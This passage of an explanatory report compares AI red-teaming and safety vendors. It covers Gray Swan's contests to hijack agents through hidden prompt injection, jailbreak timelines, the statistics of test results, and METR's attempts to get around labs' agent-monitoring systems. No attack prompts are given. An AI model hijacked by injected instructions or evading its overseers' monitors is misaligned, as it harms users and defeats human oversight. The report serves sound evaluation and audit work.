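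Scale has since turned towards other customers. Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became its chief executive on August 10, 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that the company's applications business, which builds AI systems for large organisations, was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months.

On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off staff in its frontier data team, which refines and evaluates models for AI laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, recounts the report and puts the number at dozens, citing a person familiar with the matter. Scale confirmed the restructuring but gave no figure, and said it was still investing in the business. It is not clear whether any of those laid off did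 red-teaming. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team serves, so they may have kept some work with Scale.

Meta's stake matters much less to Scale's newer customers. A hospital or bank that wants its chatbot tested has few secrets that would interest Meta. Alice has an obvious advantage as an outside tester for laboratories that compete with Meta, since no AI laboratory is known to own a large part of it.

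### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a start-up in Pittsburgh, finds many of its attackers through contests. On its Arena website, people compete for money by trying to make AI models break their rules. The company also tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Gray Swan opened the Arena in September 2024, when most of the targets were chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, its co-founder and chief executive, told Kahn that contestants broke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The best player was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a laboratory recruiting security staff would probably never have interviewed. The main attraction of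 an open contest is that it finds such people.

The company relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the model developer Reflection AI funded the prizes. Contestants had to hijack agents through hidden prompt injection in simulated environments, which kept any damage away from real websites and accounts. New scenarios came out each week until November 2.

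Unlike a chatbot, an agent under attack might itself do something harmful. Gray Swan therefore tries to break out of its own environments before contestants use them, and monitors the agents. A person must also operate every agent in the contest. Anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from this competition and later ones.

Every model on the public site has its guardrails on. For more sensitive work, Gray Swan runs private arenas, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. These attacks can show what a model would do if its protections failed. But a private arena loses some of the appeal of a contest, because only people Gray Swan has vetted can take part.

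The public crowd may also be getting less useful. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community, and the number has held steady only because the company works to keep them interested. The new site has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan invites the best performers to do paid testing. The company is now training some of its own experts, which makes its approach more like Scale's.

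Lakera's Gandalf also relies on volunteers, but its players all try to extract a password. Gray Swan can change the task every week and pay more for the attacks its sponsors care about. But Lakera pays no prize money for Gandalf, which has produced far more attempts.

### Hive and content classifiers

Hive's main products are classifiers, models that sort images, video, text and audio into categories. Platforms use these labels to decide what to remove. A dating app, for example, could send each new profile photo to a classifier and get back separate scores for nudity, violence and other categories. The app's operator sets the threshold for each category, as it would with a guardrail.

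Hive also sells detectors for AI-generated media. These are separate from its content classifiers because an image may be harmful or harmless whether or not it is AI-generated. The dating app might want both, a classifier to catch obscene photos and a detector to catch a fraudster who uses an AI-generated face. The detectors need regular retraining because each new image generator leaves different traces.

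This puts Hive in competition with the moderation platform that Alice still sells. A classifier judges one item at a time and is fast and cheap enough to run on every upload, while ActiveFence specialised in tracking the people behind the content. Large platforms have reason to buy both services, which overlap most when the abuse is visible in the item itself.

Content classifiers can also work as guardrails. The developer of an image generator could run one on every picture before the user sees it. A classifier would be little help against prompt injection, though, because a malicious instruction, such as one to forward a user's inbox, may contain nothing obscene or violent. Classifiers also don't test how a system fails under attack, so a company that needs red-teaming as well would need to check whether Hive offers it.

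The table sets the six vendors side by side.

| Vendor | Main service | Main buyer | Source of attack or training data | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Red-teaming, guardrails and moderation | AI laboratories, companies that deploy AI, online platforms | Private archive of real-world abuse | Private investors, including Apax Digital |
| Lakera | Guardrails and red-teaming | Large companies that deploy AI | Players of the Gandalf game | Check Point |
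| Protect AI | Model scanning, red-teaming and guardrails | Corporate security departments | More than 500 attacks; origin not given | Palo Alto Networks |
| Scale AI | Training data, AI applications and expert red-teaming | AI laboratories, large companies, government | Prompts written by hired experts | Meta (49%, non-voting) and other shareholders |
| Gray Swan | Red-teaming through contests and private tests | AI laboratories | Contestants and vetted testers | Private start-up |
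| Hive | Content classifiers and detection of AI-generated media | Online platforms | Labelled examples of content | Private company |

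## What paid red-teaming can and cannot show

Companies hire Alice, Scale AI and Gray Swan to find a model's failures before anyone else does, and many would also like to hear that the model is safe. Red-teamers are good at finding failures, but even the most skilled can say much less about whether a model is safe. Outsiders learn even less because the client usually decides what to publish.

### Failures and clean results

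A failure that the client can reproduce proves that a weakness exists. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to draft a message asking for a customer's one-time code, the bank can send the same prompt and look at the answer. It doesn't matter who the tester was, who paid, or how many other attempts didn't work.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester sends the chatbot 1,000 prompts, drawn at random and independently from the kind that users will send, and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting 1,000 harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate just under this limit would still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million uses. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so a tester would need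 about three million harmless answers, with no failures, to lower it to one in a million.

Real red-teaming prompts are rarely independent, because testers tend to write many versions of the same few ideas. If the 1,000 prompts are ten tricks, each reworded 100 times, and all the versions of a trick succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten independent attempts. The limit then rises from 0.3% to about 26%.

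The limit also fails against someone searching for a weakness, because it describes the average over ordinary messages, while an attacker picks the messages most likely to work and learns from each refusal. Even without learning from refusals, an attacker who sent 1,000 unrelated prompts would have a 95% chance of at least one success at a failure rate of 0.3%. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that models with strong results on standard safety benchmarks did much worse under adversarial testing.

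Clean results also go out of date. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as The Next Web summarises it, found that new attack techniques emerge faster than defences can block them. A model that withstood every known attack in March may fail against a new one in June, even if nobody has changed it.

A clean result still has some value. If a team broke the last version of a model within an hour but can't break the new version in a week, the new version is probably harder to break. But a reader can only draw that conclusion if the testers report how long they tried, what access they had and which techniques they used, because "no critical findings" could follow a month of expert work or an afternoon of trying old jailbreaks.

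### ViSAFE Bench and the trouble with refusal rates

For ViSAFE Bench, its test of image generators, Alice ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 models and found that half of all outputs were unsafe. It also found that models could refuse often and still produce unsafe images.

For example, one image generator might refuse 70 of every 100 adversarial prompts but produce unsafe pictures for 24 of the other 30. Another might refuse only 10 but usually draw something harmless instead of what the user asked for, so that 18 of its 90 pictures are unsafe. The first generator produces more unsafe pictures, but a developer who reported only refusal rates would make it look safer.

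If "outputs" in the headline figure means images and excludes refusals, fewer than half of the prompts led to an unsafe image. With a refusal rate of 40%, for example, the share would be 30%. Because the prompts were adversarial, the figure also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see an unsafe image.

The results also depend on who judged the pictures. Testing fourteen models on 1,510 prompts produces 21,140 attempts, which is a lot for people to review by hand, and software misses many harmful pictures. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested image generators on requests for pictures that look innocuous but would help somebody do harm, as a convincing forged document might. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, caught 14.6% of the harmful pictures, and GPT-5.4, working from a general safety policy, caught 62.6%. A benchmark that relied on a judge like either one would undercount that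 kind of harm.

The eleven generators in *FVH-Bench* refused 2.45% of requests on average. A model can therefore refuse most requests for sexual images but hardly any for useful forgeries, so a refusal rate means little without a list of the harms tested.

Alice sells red-teaming to companies that make image generators, so a high failure rate is good advertising. This kind of claim is also the easiest for others to check, because anyone with the prompts and access to the models can generate the pictures and look at them. However, if every prompt is public, developers could train their models on those exact prompts, and later scores would then be a poor measure of how the models handle new attacks. A common compromise is to publish some of the prompts and keep the rest private, as Scale has done with FORTRESS.

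If any of the 14 models were made by Alice's clients, a ranking of the models would be harder to trust than the overall failure rate. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, is one of Alice's clients.

### The client's control over the test

Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes its work for Black Forest Labs. Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts by hand, focusing on child safety, deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images. Early versions of FLUX, which had not yet been safety-trained, produced some of this material. Black Forest Labs used the findings to retrain the model and revise its policies, and Alice tested again before major updates and launches.

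The testing was useful, and the early failures are good evidence that it found something. The evidence for the finished model is weaker. Alice concludes that the client could "release with confidence" but gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining. Even 500 answers without a failure from the retrained model, on a fair sample of users' requests, would only have put the failure rate below about 0.6%.

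Alice also worked with Black Forest Labs to agree on risk thresholds and content boundaries, so the client helped decide what counted as a failure. This is reasonable because the developer has to operate under the policy, and testers shouldn't invent one. But a client can narrow a test until its model passes. A developer that requests tests only for nudity and violence won't learn whether its model produces forged documents, yet it can still announce that an outside firm tested the model.

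Developers have had similar freedom in choosing benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. It also criticized outside evaluations as often opaque. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, and nobody else could corroborate the tests that METR and others had run before release. A government body and a nonprofit therefore had the same problem as a commercial tester. Profit makes secrecy more convenient, but much of it comes from testing someone else's products.

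A company that sells both the test and the remedy has a separate conflict of interest. Every failure that WonderBuild finds in a bank's chatbot is a reason for the bank to buy WonderFence, Alice's guardrail, so Alice has a motive to report many failures and rate them severe. When the client is a laboratory about to release a model, Alice may instead have a motive to report fewer failures and rate them less severe, because a tester who delays the launch may not get the next contract.

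Exaggerated failures are a smaller danger than omitted ones, because the bank can repeat each reported failure and decide whether it matters. It can't check attacks that the tester never tried or left out of the report. To look for such gaps, a client could hire two firms separately and compare their lists. If each found 20 serious failures and only two appeared on both lists, there would probably be many more that neither had found.

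Alice's chief executive won't name the models the company tests, so readers see only the case studies that clients have approved and can't tell how many other tests went badly. If a firm tested ten models and four did well, it could publish accurate case studies of those four and still give the wrong impression of the ten.

Alice and its clients have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. A laboratory would be reluctant to share an unreleased model with testers who were free to publish their findings, and the public benefits more when a weakness is fixed before release than when it is disclosed afterwards. Specialists in child abuse or fraud are scarce, so a laboratory that refused to hire commercial testers might end up with worse ones. Publishing a working attack also helps attackers, particularly if other models share the weakness.

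That last argument applies to the prompts but not the numbers. A tester could publish how many attacks it tried, in which categories, and how many worked before and after the fixes, without giving anybody a usable prompt. Scale did something close to this when it summarised the results of its 1,849 prompts on cyber misuse as violation rates.

Reputation is the weakest of the replies, because missing obvious failures can lose a firm business only if people can connect those failures to the firm. When users break a newly released model, they usually don't know who tested it, what the developer asked the testers to do, or whether the testers found the weakness and the developer released the model anyway.

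A public ranking avoids part of the problem because it names the models. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index with 56 models. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. The index can help a bank choose a model, but it can't test the bank's own rules. Commercial testers Alice, Gray Swan and Scale all supported the risk taxonomy published with the index, and a version of Scale's FORTRESS is one of the index's five tests.

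### METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

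METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR was estimating a company's pace of research, while commercial red-teamers try to break a product, so it is more useful to compare who controlled the findings in each case.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining its redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it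 could and could not discuss.

METR also published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No outsider could have noticed the difference without seeing both versions.

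In an earlier such disagreement, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR also lists work closer to red-teaming, namely three-week attempts to get around the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It reported new vulnerabilities at both companies, so laboratories will evidently accept a public statement that a weakness exists.

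Not everyone regards METR as independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

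These objections are serious, and the lack of a fee doesn't resolve them. An evaluator needs the laboratories' permission to study the most advanced models, and may soften its criticism to keep it. Two published disagreements in six months are evidence against that, though they don't show what METR might have written with guaranteed access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished for fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress should demand the full version, which would address the problem better than any promise between METR and Anthropic.

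Alice could ask its clients for the same right to disclose redactions. It would then have to say in a case study that the client had removed findings, even if it couldn't describe them. Clients would probably resist, since a buyer of private testing has less reason than a company publishing a risk report to draw attention to omissions.

### Outside auditors by December 31

The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps carry out a voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Reuters reported the dates in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

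The order matters because an auditor starts with a standard, or with a claim the company has made, and checks the evidence against it. A red-teamer starts with a system and looks for ways to make it fail. If a developer had promised to test every model for help with cyberattacks before release, a red-teamer would try to get such help from the model, while an auditor would ask whether the developer ran the tests, whether it tested the version it released, who saw the results and what they did about the failures. If the company's promises were modest enough, it could pass the audit with a model that a good red-teamer would quickly break.

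Auditors also write for people other than the client, so their independence matters more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", a phrase broad enough to cover much testing that an accountant would not call an audit.

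Anthropic has named METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others in October. None of the six vendors compared here is on that list. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

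Four of the companies that need auditors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, are already on Alice's customer list, though they don't all buy the same thing. In its August funding announcement, Alice names Anthropic and Google among the laboratories whose models it tests before release, but mentions Meta only as a platform whose users it protects.

Those contracts would give Alice a head start in understanding the companies' systems, but they would also give it a conflict of interest as an auditor. If Alice audited Anthropic's safety testing, it would partly be judging its own work. It might also hesitate to criticise a customer that provided much of its revenue. Scale would have a clearer conflict in auditing Meta, which owns 49% of it.

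Alice could more easily work for the auditor. An AI auditor without its own red team could hire Alice, much as an accounting firm hires a surveyor to value a building. The auditor would then choose what Alice tested and receive the full list of failures, including any the developer would rather leave out.
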